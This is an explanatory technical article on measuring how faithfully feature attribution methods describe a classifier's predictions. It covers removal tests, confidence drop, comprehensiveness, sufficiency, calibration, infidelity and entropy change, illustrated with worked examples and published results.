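# Measuring explanation faithfulness through changes in a model's output: confidence drop, entropy change and prediction flips

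## What the test does: remove features and watch the output

A feature attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by scoring how much each part of the input, such as a word, a pixel or a table column, contributed to it. A removal test checks these scores by removing the highest-scoring parts, running the model again and measuring how much the output changes. If the scores describe the model well, the output should change more than it does when the same number of parts are removed at random.

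The models are mostly classifiers, which take an input x and return a probability for every class on a fixed list. The probabilities sum to 1, and the most probable class is the model's prediction. Film reviews are a convenient example because the classes are simple and readers have their own view of which words matter. In *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017) computed word scores for sentences such as "a worthy entry into a very difficult genre". They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the model's output score backwards through the network and divides it among the inputs. For the class "very positive", "worthy" received a positive score and "difficult" a negative one, so "difficult" counted against the class.

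The numbers below are invented. They are for a simpler model with two classes, which gives this sentence a probability of 0.90 for "positive" and 0.10 for "negative".

| a | worthy | entry | into | a | very | difficult | genre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.01 | −0.05 | −0.31 | 0.04 |

### Why there is no answer key

The scores in the table look sensible, but that doesn't show they are right. The model may rely on "genre" because that word happened to appear mostly in favourable reviews during training. An attribution that highlights "worthy" would then convince readers but misdescribe the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. In the paper's example,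 a judge reads a forecast of reoffending with an explanation and assumes that the explanation gives the model's real grounds. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that situation.

Attribution methods need testing because they often contradict one another. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Every method also makes assumptions, such as what it means for a feature to be absent, and the heatmap does not show them.

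Asking people which explanation is better does not show which is faithful because, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, anyone who could recognise a faithful explanation would already understand the model and would not need one. They also reject user performance as a test. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because they could tell from the highlighting whether the model was right, even though the highlighting has nothing to do with how the model works. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people marked the supporting passages, makes the same distinction, counting agreement with the human markings as plausibility and measuring faithfulness separately.

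Images give a stronger reason to distrust human reference answers. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) studied a network that reads handwritten digits. For a 3, their method gave high scores to some blank pixels on the left, where extra strokes would have made an 8. A grader who expected high scores only on the ink would have marked this as a mistake. But when they inverted only the high-scoring pixels outside the digit, the network's score for the correct class fell fast, which showed that the network did rely on the blank area.

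So the correct attribution is usually unknown, as *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) also notes. One exception is *AttributionLab* (2023), which uses designed environments where the relevant features are known in advance and grades attribution methods by how well their scores match those features. This can expose faults in a method, but it doesn't show whether the method is right about another model trained on ordinary data. For such a model, researchers usually remove the features and observe the effect on the prediction, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018) call a proxy notion of importance in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*.

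The proxy assumes that some parts of the input matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of heatmaps as explanations to this assumption, which they report without endorsing. It can fail in ordinary text. Suppose a review contains both "worthy" and "superb", and either word alone is enough to make the model confident. Removing one of them barely changes the output, even though the model uses both.

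### The procedure

The test runs as follows.

1. Run the model on the unaltered input x and record the probability of every class. The most probable class is the original class, c.
2. Rank the features by attribution score, highest first.
3. Choose a number k and make an altered input x′ by removing the top k features. A companion test keeps only the top k and removes everything else.
4. Run the model on x′ and read off the probability of c, even if another class now comes first.
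5. Compare this output with the one from step 1.
6. Repeat over many inputs and combine the results. Do the same with k randomly chosen features per input, as a baseline.

Unless stated otherwise, removing a feature means masking it, which replaces each removed word with a neutral placeholder and each removed pixel or table entry with a fixed value. Masking is simple, but it can produce inputs unlike those in the model's training data, and the output may then change more because the input is unusual than because evidence is missing. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) addresses this concern in its definition of faithfulness. The scores must predict the effects of a stated family of interventions to within a tolerance, and the model's training must have included inputs altered in that way.

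Suppose masking "worthy" changes the two probabilities in the example from 0.90 and 0.10 to 0.35 and 0.65. There are three common ways to measure this change. The confidence drop is the fall in the probability of the original class, here 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55. The change in entropy measures how much more evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes, here a rise from 0.325 to 0.647 with natural logarithms. A prediction flip is a change in the most probable class, here from "positive" to "negative". The measures can complement each other. *On Thin Ice* (2025), on models for wildlife monitoring, reports confidence drops together with flips, so that a loss of confidence is recorded even when the prediction doesn't flip.

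Step 4 is easy to get wrong in code. A script that takes the highest probability before and after masking would compare 0.90 with 0.65 and report a drop of 0.25, less than half the true figure, because the 0.65 belongs to the other class. The test can also track either the class the model predicted or the true label. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, reports that such tests are sensitive to this choice, to the size of the removed pieces and to what replaces them. The predicted class is the better default for testing faithfulness because an explanation should accurately describe what the model did, even when its prediction was wrong.

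Many variants of the test change the order in which testers remove features or how many they remove. The catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, distinguishes removing the most relevant features first, which should weaken the prediction quickly, from removing the least relevant first, which should have little effect until many are gone. Adding features back to a blank input is equivalent to removing them in the opposite order. Some testers remove a preset number of features and compare probabilities, while others, as *Robust Infidelity* (2023) describes, continue until the predicted label changes.

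### From flipped pixels to deleted words

The test in this form comes from the digit experiments of Bach and colleagues. Their pixels ran from −1 for white to 1 for black, so they could "flip" a pixel by multiplying it by −1. On 1,011 images of threes and 983 of fours, flipping the highest-scoring pixels first made the score for the correct class fall sharply, while flipping the pixels with scores nearest zero lowered it very slowly. They also saw that the method would not carry over easily to photographs, where a gray box hides a flower well enough but does little to hide a gray road.

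Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, extended the method to photographs by overwriting blocks of 9 × 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant block. They overwrote 100 blocks per image, 15.7% of its area, on 5,040 images from each of three datasets, and repeated the process ten times to average out the randomness. They compared three attribution methods with a random ordering of the blocks. LRP produced the largest average fall in the model's score on all three datasets. Sensitivity maps, which score a pixel by how strongly the output reacts to a tiny change in it, did worse than the random order on SUN397. The model's score also falls when blocks are removed at random, so without that baseline the sensitivity maps would have seemed modestly effective there.

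All five authors had worked on LRP, the method that won the comparison. Samek and colleagues reply that the test assumes only that a good heatmap ranks regions by their relevance to the classification, and that this assumption is independent of the principle behind LRP. The reply is fair about the ranking. Random blocks of colour are still not a neutral way to remove part of a photograph, although the comparison used the same blocks for every method.

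A year later, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied the test to text in *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, using a network that sorts newsgroup posts into twenty topics. They deleted a word by setting its word vector, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, to zero. On posts the network had classified correctly, deleting words in order of LRP score lowered accuracy faster than deleting them by sensitivity score, and both lowered it faster than random deletion. On posts it had misclassified, they deleted the words with the lowest scores for the true topic first, and accuracy rose. This showed that negative scores had picked out words that counted against the right answer, which deleting only the top-ranked words would not have revealed.

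Building on work by Yu and colleagues, DeYoung and colleagues later turned removal into two standard measures for text. Comprehensiveness is the drop in confidence after removing the highlighted words, and sufficiency is the drop after keeping only those words. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency. The sufficiency score can be confusing at first because a low number means that the words suffice.

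### Three choices in every test

By now there are many such measures, and they do not always agree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, bring eight of them into one formula. Let s be the model's score for the original class, for instance its probability, and e the explanation. Then

faithfulness of e = A over ω ~ ν of [ ℓ(ω; s) ]

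Here ν determines which comparisons ω the tester makes, each of which pairs x with an altered input x′. The rule ℓ rates the model's response, using only s(x) and s(x′) from the model. The rule A combines the ratings into one number, with higher values for more faithful explanations. Five of the eight measures look like this:

| Measure | Altered inputs (ν) | Rating of the response (ℓ) | Combination (A) |
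|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | Top-ranked features removed | s(x) − s(x′) | Single comparison |
| Sufficiency | Only top-ranked features kept | s(x′) − s(x) | Single comparison |
| Area over the perturbation curve | Larger and larger top-ranked sets removed | s(x) − s(x′) | Mean |
| Prediction gap on important features | Top-ranked features disturbed with random noise | Size of the change, ignoring its sign | Mean |
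| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of n features replaced | Score drop, paired with the set's summed attributions | Pearson correlation |

The area over the perturbation curve, which averages the drop over successive removals, scores each response exactly as comprehensiveness does and differs only in the inputs it compares. The prediction gap differs from comprehensiveness in a way that is easy to overlook. It measures the size of the change but not its sign, so an explanation scores higher when disturbing its top features makes the model more confident, while comprehensiveness would give it a lower score for the same result. The formula covers only tests that leave the model unchanged, which excludes those that retrain it after removing features.

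Shanklin and colleagues argue that most of the disagreement starts before any measurement, because an attribution does not specify what it claims. The 0.62 next to "worthy" could mean that the word is necessary for the prediction, in which case removing it should lower the score. It could also mean that the word is enough to support the prediction, in which case the score should hold up when the rest of the sentence is masked. Or the numbers could predict score changes, so that masking "worthy" should lower the score by about 0.62 and masking "difficult" should raise it by 0.31. (That increase is impossible on a probability scale, since the score starts at 0.90 and cannot exceed 1.) An explanation can be right on one reading and wrong on another, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that measures matched to the three readings can rank the same explanations in opposite orders.

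Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice of reading has to depend on how the explanation will be used. Their example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which states the principal reasons for the refusal. One procedure, from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, finds the reasons by replacing the applicant's details with those of an approved reference profile. The researchers illustrate it with a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each predictor. Shanklin and colleagues prefer a reference near the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the applicant fell short of approval, not why they fell short of an unusually strong applicant. The purpose of the notice doesn't settle how to treat two factors that raise the estimated risk only in combination. Shanklin and colleagues find reasons for and against splitting the effect between the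 two, and leave the choice open.

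## Measuring the drop in the predicted class's probability

For an input x, its altered version x′ and the original class c, the formula is

confidence drop = p_c(x) − p_c(x′)

The drop ranges from p_c(x) − 1, when removal raises the class's probability to one, to p_c(x), when removal lowers it to zero. A probability that starts at 0.90 can therefore fall by up to 0.90 but rise by at most 0.10.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

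DeYoung and colleagues measure the drop twice for each explanation. Let R be the set of words the explanation selects, x∖R the input without those words, and x_R those words alone. Then

comprehensiveness = p_c(x) − p_c(x∖R)

sufficiency = p_c(x) − p_c(x_R)

For the invented film review, an explanation that selects only "worthy" has a comprehensiveness of 0.55. If the model assigns "positive" a probability of 0.90 given the whole sentence and 0.82 given "worthy" alone, the sufficiency is 0.08.

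An attribution scores every word but provides no cut-off, so the tester has to decide how many top words go into R. For each dataset, DeYoung and colleagues set this number to the average length of the passages people marked. They also averaged the drop over several cut-offs, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%, which gives the area over the perturbation curve.

Removing R tests whether the rest of the input is enough to support the prediction, while keeping only R tests whether the words in R are enough. The results differ when words provide the same evidence or depend on each other. In the review where either "worthy" or "superb" is enough, suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if the input contains at least one of them and 0.50 if it contains neither. In a second review, "not bad", suppose the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.90 for the two words together,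 0.10 for "bad" alone, and 0.50 for "not" alone or for neither word.

| Review | Words selected | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| "worthy", "superb" | worthy | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| "worthy", "superb" | worthy, superb | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| "not bad" | not | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| "not bad" | not, bad | 0.40 | 0.00 |

In the first review, an explanation containing only "worthy" gets a perfect sufficiency score. Its comprehensiveness is zero, the same as for an explanation containing only a comma. "Worthy" is enough to support the prediction, but the explanation omits half the evidence, and only the removal test shows this.

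In the second review, selecting "not" alone gives a higher comprehensiveness than selecting both words, because removing only "not" leaves "bad", which counts against the predicted class. Removing both words leaves no clear evidence for or against the class. A more complete explanation can therefore have a lower comprehensiveness, although in this case the pair scores better on sufficiency.

Real models produce such splits too. DeYoung and colleagues tested a classifier on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs where the task is to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first. They ranked words by attention, the weights the network uses to combine its representations of the words. Removing the high-attention words lowered the predicted class's probability slightly more than removing random words did (a comprehensiveness of 0.105 against 0.081), but keeping only those words also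 lowered it more than keeping only random ones (a sufficiency of 0.583 against 0.487, where lower is better). LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the classifier's predictions on many altered copies of the input, beat the random ranking on both measures, with a comprehensiveness of 0.437 and a sufficiency of 0.389.

A sufficiency of 0.389 is still a large loss of confidence, but there is no fixed threshold for an acceptable score, so the random ranking serves as the baseline. On film reviews, random words had a comprehensiveness of 0.058 and a sufficiency of 0.330. A sufficiency of 0.2 would therefore be a fair result there, while a comprehensiveness of 0.2 would be more than three times the random figure.

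### Probability, logit or log-odds

Both formulas use probabilities, but a classifier computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one per class. If z_j is the logit of class j, then

p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With two classes, only the margin m = z_c − z_other matters, and p_c = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)). The margin is also the log-odds of the class, ln(p_c / (1 − p_c)). A tester can measure the drop on any of these scales, and the choice can change the result considerably, because probability hardly moves once a model is very confident. Removing evidence worth 3 units of margin has these effects at two starting points:

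| Margin | Probability | Confidence drop |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 4 | 0.999 to 0.982 | 0.017 |
| 1 to −2 | 0.731 to 0.119 | 0.612 |

The same loss of evidence produces a drop about 36 times as large in the second case because the probability curve flattens near 0 and 1, an effect called saturation. The slope of the probability against the margin is p(1 − p), which is about 0.197 at a margin of 1 but 0.0009 at a margin of 7. The average confidence drop over a dataset therefore depends mostly on the inputs the model was initially unsure about.

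Saturation can even reverse a comparison between two attribution methods. Suppose the test has two inputs, with margins of 7 and 1. Removing the top features of method A lowers the margins by 5 and 1, and removing those of method B lowers them by 1 and 2. Method A has the larger average fall in log-odds, 3.0 against 1.5, but B has the larger average fall in probability, 0.232 against 0.175. A found much more of the evidence behind the confident prediction, but saturation keeps the resulting fall in probability small.

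With more than two classes, the raw logit z_c has a fault of its own. If removing a word lowers every class's logit by 2, z_c falls by 2 while all the probabilities stay as they were, and a test on raw logits would report a large effect where the prediction has not changed at all. The log-odds avoid this, since they compare the class with its rivals:

ln(p_c / (1 − p_c)) = z_c − ln Σ_{j≠c} exp(z_j)

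Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so a few extreme inputs can dominate an average, and a probability rounded to exactly 1 gives an infinite value. It is safer to compute log-odds from the logits and to report the median with the mean.

Shanklin and colleagues allow either probability or logit as the score in their general formula. Their credit example follows the Wells Fargo researchers in using the log-odds of default, so a higher score supports the refusal being explained. In *The Directed Prediction Change*, Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025) computed their attributions on logits and evaluated them on probabilities, which they describe as common practice. With two classes and one input, mixing the scales does little harm to a ranking of single-feature effects, because probability always rises with the margin. It matters much more for a measure that compares the numerical size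 of an attribution with the size of a drop, because the two are in different units.

Probability is the natural scale for showing how much the confidence seen by a user of the model would fall. Log-odds are better for comparing how much evidence two explanations identified, especially when the model nearly always gives its predicted class a probability above 0.99. Reporting both requires no additional model runs.

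### Calibration

A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of its predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. The usual measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gaps between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

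Poor calibration distorts confidence drops even when the explanation stays the same. A standard way to correct an overconfident model is to divide all its logits by a constant called the temperature. With a temperature of 2, a fall in the logit margin from 7 to 4 becomes a fall from 3.5 to 2, and the confidence drop grows from 0.017 to 0.090. A fall from 1 to −2 becomes a fall from 0.5 to −1, and the confidence drop shrinks from 0.612 to 0.354. The model's predictions don't change, and in a two-class task neither does its ranking of altered inputs, but the first comprehensiveness score is now about five times as high and the second is little more than half its original value.

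In *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026) measured both faithfulness and calibration while compressing language models. They took five models with four to eight billion parameters and removed up to sixteen attention layers from each, one at a time. Attention layers pass information between words. They computed attributions for 200 examples from each of eight datasets, using LIME and Kernel SHAP, a related method that estimates each word's average contribution across many subsets of words.

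Deleting up to eight layers lowered accuracy by less than 0.06 in most cases, but the faithfulness scores often changed much more. For Llama-2 on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, deleting eight layers lowered accuracy from 0.777 to 0.765 and LIME's comprehensiveness from 0.282 to 0.112. Calibration worsened in 31 of the 40 combinations of model and dataset. Seven of the nine exceptions involved the two Qwen-3 models, whose calibration improved on sentiment tasks. Tropeano and colleagues suggest that deleting layers made these models both less confident and less accurate, which can narrow the gap between confidence and accuracy.

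They conclude that compression makes explanations less faithful. They also note that the compressed models are less confident on average, which could account for the result instead, because a lower starting probability tends to reduce both comprehensiveness and sufficiency. The results for Mistral on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, fit this second possibility. Deleting a single layer lowered comprehensiveness from 0.110 to 0.049, which indicates less faithful explanations, and sufficiency from 0.126 to 0.029, which indicates more faithful ones. Accuracy rose from 0.689 to 0.790. A general loss of confidence would lower both scores even if the quality of the explanations had not changed.

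Lower confidence doesn't explain everything in the data, because on its own it should not move comprehensiveness and sufficiency in opposite directions. Deleting one layer from Llama-3 lowered its comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 0.384 to 0.088 and raised its sufficiency from 0.127 to 0.349. Both changes are for the worse, though accuracy changed by at most 0.001. After four layers were deleted, both scores were almost back to their original values. Swings this large make a single comparison between two models hard to interpret. Comparing two explanations of the same model on the same inputs is much safer, because the starting probabilities are identical. A comparison across models should at least report the average starting confidence, and preferably the drop in log-odds as well.

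### Signed and absolute change

A negative confidence drop means the model became more confident in its original class after words were removed. DeYoung and colleagues call this counter-intuitive for comprehensiveness, because removing the reasons for a prediction should not strengthen it. For sufficiency, a negative value is good. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, LIME's top words had an average sufficiency of −0.079, so the model was on average more confident when it saw only those words than when it saw the whole text.

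Negative comprehensiveness can mean that the attribution is wrong, but the tester may also have ranked the words in a way that guarantees it. Many people rank words by the absolute value of their scores. In the invented film review, this puts "difficult" second, behind "worthy", even though "difficult" has a negative score, which predicts that removing it will raise the probability. If an explanation consists only of words with negative scores, a negative drop confirms the explanation.

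The prediction gap on important features, or PGI, sidesteps the question, since it averages the absolute change in the score s when the tester adds random noise to the top-ranked features:

PGI = average of |s(x) − s(x′)|

The measure uses the absolute value of the change because noise can move the score in either direction. Suppose the score is linear in an applicant's income, with weight w, and the noise is as likely to raise the income as to lower it. The increases and decreases in the score then cancel, so the average signed change is zero however large w is. With normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, the average absolute change is |w|σ√(2/π), or about 0.8|w|σ, which grows with the size of the weight. A companion measure adds noise to the remaining features instead, and for that measure a smaller change is better. Neither measure can show whether a higher income raises or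 lowers the score.

Taking the absolute value of the total change does not help when features for and against a class are masked together. Suppose masking "worthy" takes the probability from 0.90 to 0.35, masking "difficult" alone takes it to 0.97, and masking both takes it to 0.70. Together, the two most influential words in the sentence then produce a drop of 0.20, compared with 0.55 for "worthy" alone. A method therefore gets a worse score for correctly ranking "difficult" second.

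Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that this cancellation has misled research on models for time series, where a test usually masks many points at once. They propose removing points one by one, in order of absolute attribution, and adding up the change at every step. If x_k is the input after k removals and F is the vector of all class probabilities, their cumulative prediction difference (CPD) is

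CPD = Σ_{k=0}^{K−1} ‖F(x_k) − F(x_{k+1})‖₁

The double bars with the subscript mean the sum of the absolute changes over all classes. With two classes, this is twice the absolute change in either class's probability. In the film review, removing "worthy" and then "difficult" changes the probability by 0.55 and then by 0.35. These changes no longer cancel, so CPD is 2 × (0.55 + 0.35) = 1.80.

Jang and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients from the MIMIC-III hospital records. They used integrated gradients, a method that adds up the model's gradients (its sensitivities to tiny changes in each feature) along a path from a blank input to the real one. When they masked the top 10% of points together, 85.5% of predictions stayed the same with points ranked by signed attribution, against 97.4% with points ranked by absolute attribution. Fewer unchanged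 predictions count as better, so the signed ranking did better on this test. On CPD over the first 50 points, the absolute ranking did better, scoring 0.342 against 0.248. Three recent methods designed for time series scored between 0.013 and 0.204, far below integrated gradients, a much older method that had looked weak under the usual test.

Their new method scored highest, at 0.366, but its lead over integrated gradients was about as large as the uncertainty in either score. A larger concern is that CPD adds the size of every change in the output, even changes that later reverse, so it never decreases and is always at least as large as the overall change from start to finish. In the film review, removing "difficult" first and "worthy" second ends at the same 0.70 but gives a CPD of only 0.68. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that alternating between features that support the class and features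 that oppose it inflates CPD, and they ask testers not to use the scores' signs to order the features. A simpler safeguard is to run two tests, one removing only features with positive scores and one removing only features with negative scores, and to check that the probability falls in the first and rises in the second.

### Comparing the size of the drop with the attribution

The measures so far use attribution scores only to choose which features to remove. Comprehensiveness is the same whether "worthy" has an attribution of 0.62 or 0.32, as long as it remains the top-ranked word. Several measures also test the values of the scores by comparing each observed drop with the drop the attribution predicts. DFKI's catalogue groups these measures by how they make the comparison. Some use the raw attributions, some scale them by the size of the disturbance, and others add up the attributions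 of all the changed features.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used an early version of this measure in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*. They removed features, recorded how far the predicted class's probability fell, and computed the correlation between these drops and the relevance scores. Their network adds up features, each multiplied by a coefficient, so they could remove a feature by setting its coefficient to zero. This avoids feeding the network an unusual input. It also makes a high correlation easier to get with their network than with the methods they compared it to, because the coefficient they set to zero is the one the explanation reports.

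Correlating single removals misses the case in which either of two words is enough, since both removals then show no effect. Faithfulness correlation deals with this by removing groups. The tester draws many random sets S of n features, replaces each set with baseline values, and computes

Corr_S( s(x) − s(x∖S), Σ_{i∈S} φ_i )

where φ_i is the attribution of feature i. The two words now sometimes disappear together, and an attribution that gives both of them credit will tend to do better. The choice of n matters, because with small sets in a long text the pair will almost never come up. The measure is also undefined if the drop never varies, which can happen with a saturated model.

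A correlation ignores scale. For the film review, there are three possible removals of "worthy" and "difficult":

| Words masked | Predicted drop | Observed drop |
|---|---|---|
| worthy | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| difficult | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| worthy, difficult | 0.31 | 0.20 |

The correlation between the last two columns is 0.97. If the attribution method had doubled all its scores, and so predicted a drop of 1.24 for "worthy", the correlation would still be 0.97. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a squared error, which does depend on scale. If I is a random disturbance that the tester subtracts from x, then

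infidelity = E_I [ ( I·φ − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) )² ]

The product I·φ is the change the attribution predicts, the inner bracket is the actual change in the model's output, and lower values of the metric are better. When masking switches a feature off, I·φ is the sum of the masked features' attributions. The three removals in the table then give an average squared error of 0.025, and doubling the scores raises it to 0.32. Most of the error before doubling comes from "difficult", because its score predicts a rise that is impossible on the probability scale. This limit would not apply on the log-odds scale, with attributions computed for log-odds.

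For methods such as the plain gradient, φ_i is the change in score per unit of change in the feature. For other methods, it is a contribution that already includes the size of the feature. Yeh and colleagues warn that the two kinds need separate comparisons. Mixing them up can easily be enough to give a method a bad infidelity score.

The bigger decision is which disturbances to use. Yeh and colleagues derived the attribution with the lowest possible infidelity for any given choice, and it amounts to the best linear fit to the model's responses. Several well-known methods turn out to be the winners for particular disturbances:

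| Disturbance | Attribution with the lowest infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature at a time | The gradient |
| One feature at a time set to zero | Occlusion, the drop from removing each feature alone |
| Random sets of features set to zero, with a particular weighting by set size | Shapley values, each feature's average contribution over all orders of adding features |

(In the second and third rows, the match holds after multiplying the attribution by the input.) This result unifies a scattered set of methods. It also means that a comparison that disturbs one feature at a time will favour occlusion almost by definition. The choice of disturbance should depend on what the reader is supposed to learn from the explanation, and the test report has to state which disturbance was used.

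Shanklin and colleagues built an example in which infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness each give the best score to a different explanation of the same prediction. The model has four features, and the figures below are on a probability scale.

| Attributions for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
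| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The first explanation gives the exact effect of removing each feature alone, and its infidelity is zero because the test removes features one at a time. Features 3 and 4 are near substitutes, so removing only one lowers the predicted class's probability by 0.10 or 0.05, while removing both lowers it by 0.95. The third explanation therefore scores better on comprehensiveness, even though its individual values are wrong for most features. If the infidelity test also removed pairs, the first explanation would no longer get a perfect score.

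All these comparisons need many model runs. DeYoung and colleagues chose their two measures partly because they need little computation. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) found that these two measures were faster than correlation measures and better at distinguishing real explanations from random ones. Infidelity needs even more computation because it averages over random draws. Iselborn and colleagues needed 640 draws per explanation on skin-lesion images to get estimates steady enough to separate the methods.

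Their alternative, Directed Prediction Change, drops the random draws. It removes features in order of attribution, like an ordinary removal test, but takes into account which way each feature moved. The reason is clearest for a gradient. A positive gradient for income says that a higher income raises the score. If an applicant earns less than average and the test replaces the income with the average, the income goes up and the score should rise. An ordinary removal test expects a fall and counts the rise against the explanation. Written in terms of drops, the corrected value for a step that replaces feature i is

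directed drop = sign(φ_i) × sign(x_i − x′_i) × ( s(before the step) − s(after the step) )

In the example, the second sign and the drop are both negative, so the result is positive and the gradient gets credit. The formula uses only the attribution's sign and its place in the ranking, so unlike infidelity, the measure does not test whether a score of 0.62 should have been 0.31.

Iselborn and colleagues tested Directed Prediction Change with seven attribution methods on loan records and skin-lesion images, using a linear model and a neural network for each. The linear models allow a rare check, because a linear model's gradient correctly describes how it responds to small changes. The ordinary removal test rated that gradient barely above random scores, while Directed Prediction Change rated it well above the other methods. Directed Prediction Change needed 40 model evaluations, compared with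 640 for infidelity, and on the image network it ran 8.3 times as fast by the mean and 9.9 times by the median.

The directed score's agreement with infidelity is less impressive than its speed. Low infidelity is good and a high directed score is good, so if both measure the same property, their rank correlation should be strongly negative. Over all methods except LIME, it ranged from −0.42 to −0.71 across the four models. Over the many settings of LIME, which the study analysed separately, it was −0.83 and −0.64 on two models, but −0.07 on the linear image model and +0.70 on the loan network, where the two measures largely reversed each other's rankings. Iselborn and colleagues attribute the disagreement to infidelity, whose values on the loan network were nearly identical for many settings, and to some LIME settings that gave almost every feature a score of zero. They take the disagreement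 as support for their measure. The nearly identical values are a good reason to distrust infidelity's ranking, but they do not show that the directed score's ranking is right, and the loan network has no known correct attribution against which to check either one.

The study acknowledges that the method has a further weakness on images. Each step replaces a large group of pixels, making some brighter and others darker, and summing these directions before taking the sign can hide the conflict. The case for Directed Prediction Change is therefore strongest for gradient-type attributions on tables with few columns, where each step changes one feature. For attributions that describe the difference from a baseline, such as integrated gradients or Shapley values, the ordinary drop is already the right test. The same model runs provide both measures.

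## Measuring the change in the output's entropy

The confidence drop follows the probability of one class. Entropy summarises how widely the model spreads its probability over all of them. For C classes with probabilities p_1 to p_C,

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

where a class with zero probability adds nothing. The entropy is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln C, when all classes are equally likely. Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, illustrate the definition with coins: a fair coin has an entropy of 0.693, and a coin that lands heads 99% of the time has an entropy of about 0.06. These figures are in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Software that uses base-2 logarithms gives bits, and one bit is 0.693 nats.

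Negative entropy, N = −H, is higher when the model is more certain. Taking the value before removal minus the value after it, as for the confidence drop, gives

change in negative entropy = N(x) − N(x′) = H(x′) − H(x)

A positive result means that the output became more spread out after removal. In the film review, masking "worthy" raised the entropy from 0.325 to 0.647, so the change in negative entropy is +0.322. The two minus signs make it easy to get the sign wrong, so a test report should print the formula beside the number.

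The change can be as low as −H(x), when the model puts all its probability on one class, and as high as ln C − H(x), when its output becomes uniform. For the review, the limits are −0.325 and +0.368. If the model's output is already close to uniform, its entropy can't rise much, so its scores will be low however good the explanation is.

### Distance from a uniform output

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution p is from a reference distribution q:

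D(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i ln(p_i / q_i)

It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference is the uniform distribution u, which gives every class a probability of 1/C, then

D(p‖u) = Σ_i p_i ln(C p_i) = ln C − H

The change in negative entropy is therefore the output's distance from uniform before removal minus its distance afterwards. In the film review, the distance shrinks from 0.368 to 0.046. The largest possible distance is ln C, which is 0.693 for two classes and 6.908 for a thousand, so the change should be divided by ln C when comparing tasks.

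The argument for the measure is that a model should become less certain when it loses real evidence. This assumes that a model with no evidence gives a uniform output, which is often wrong when classes are unbalanced. Suppose 5% of card payments are fraudulent and a model gives one payment a fraud probability of 0.60. If removing all the evidence returns the model to the base rate of 0.05, the confidence drop is 0.55, but the entropy falls from 0.673 to 0.199. The change in negative entropy is −0.474, so the test penalises an explanation that identified all the evidence.

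Measuring the output's distance from the class frequencies instead of from the uniform distribution fixes this case. This distance falls from 1.145 before removal to 0 after it. The tester needs only the class frequencies, or the model's average output over a large sample.

### Two classes: the same entropy on both sides of 0.5

With two classes, the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 have the same entropy as 0.1 and 0.9. A removal that reverses the decision can therefore leave the entropy where it was. Starting from a probability of 0.90 for the original class, the two measures compare as follows:

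| Probability after removal | Confidence drop | Change in negative entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.286 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.368 |
| 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.286 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.000 |
| 0.02 | 0.88 | −0.227 |

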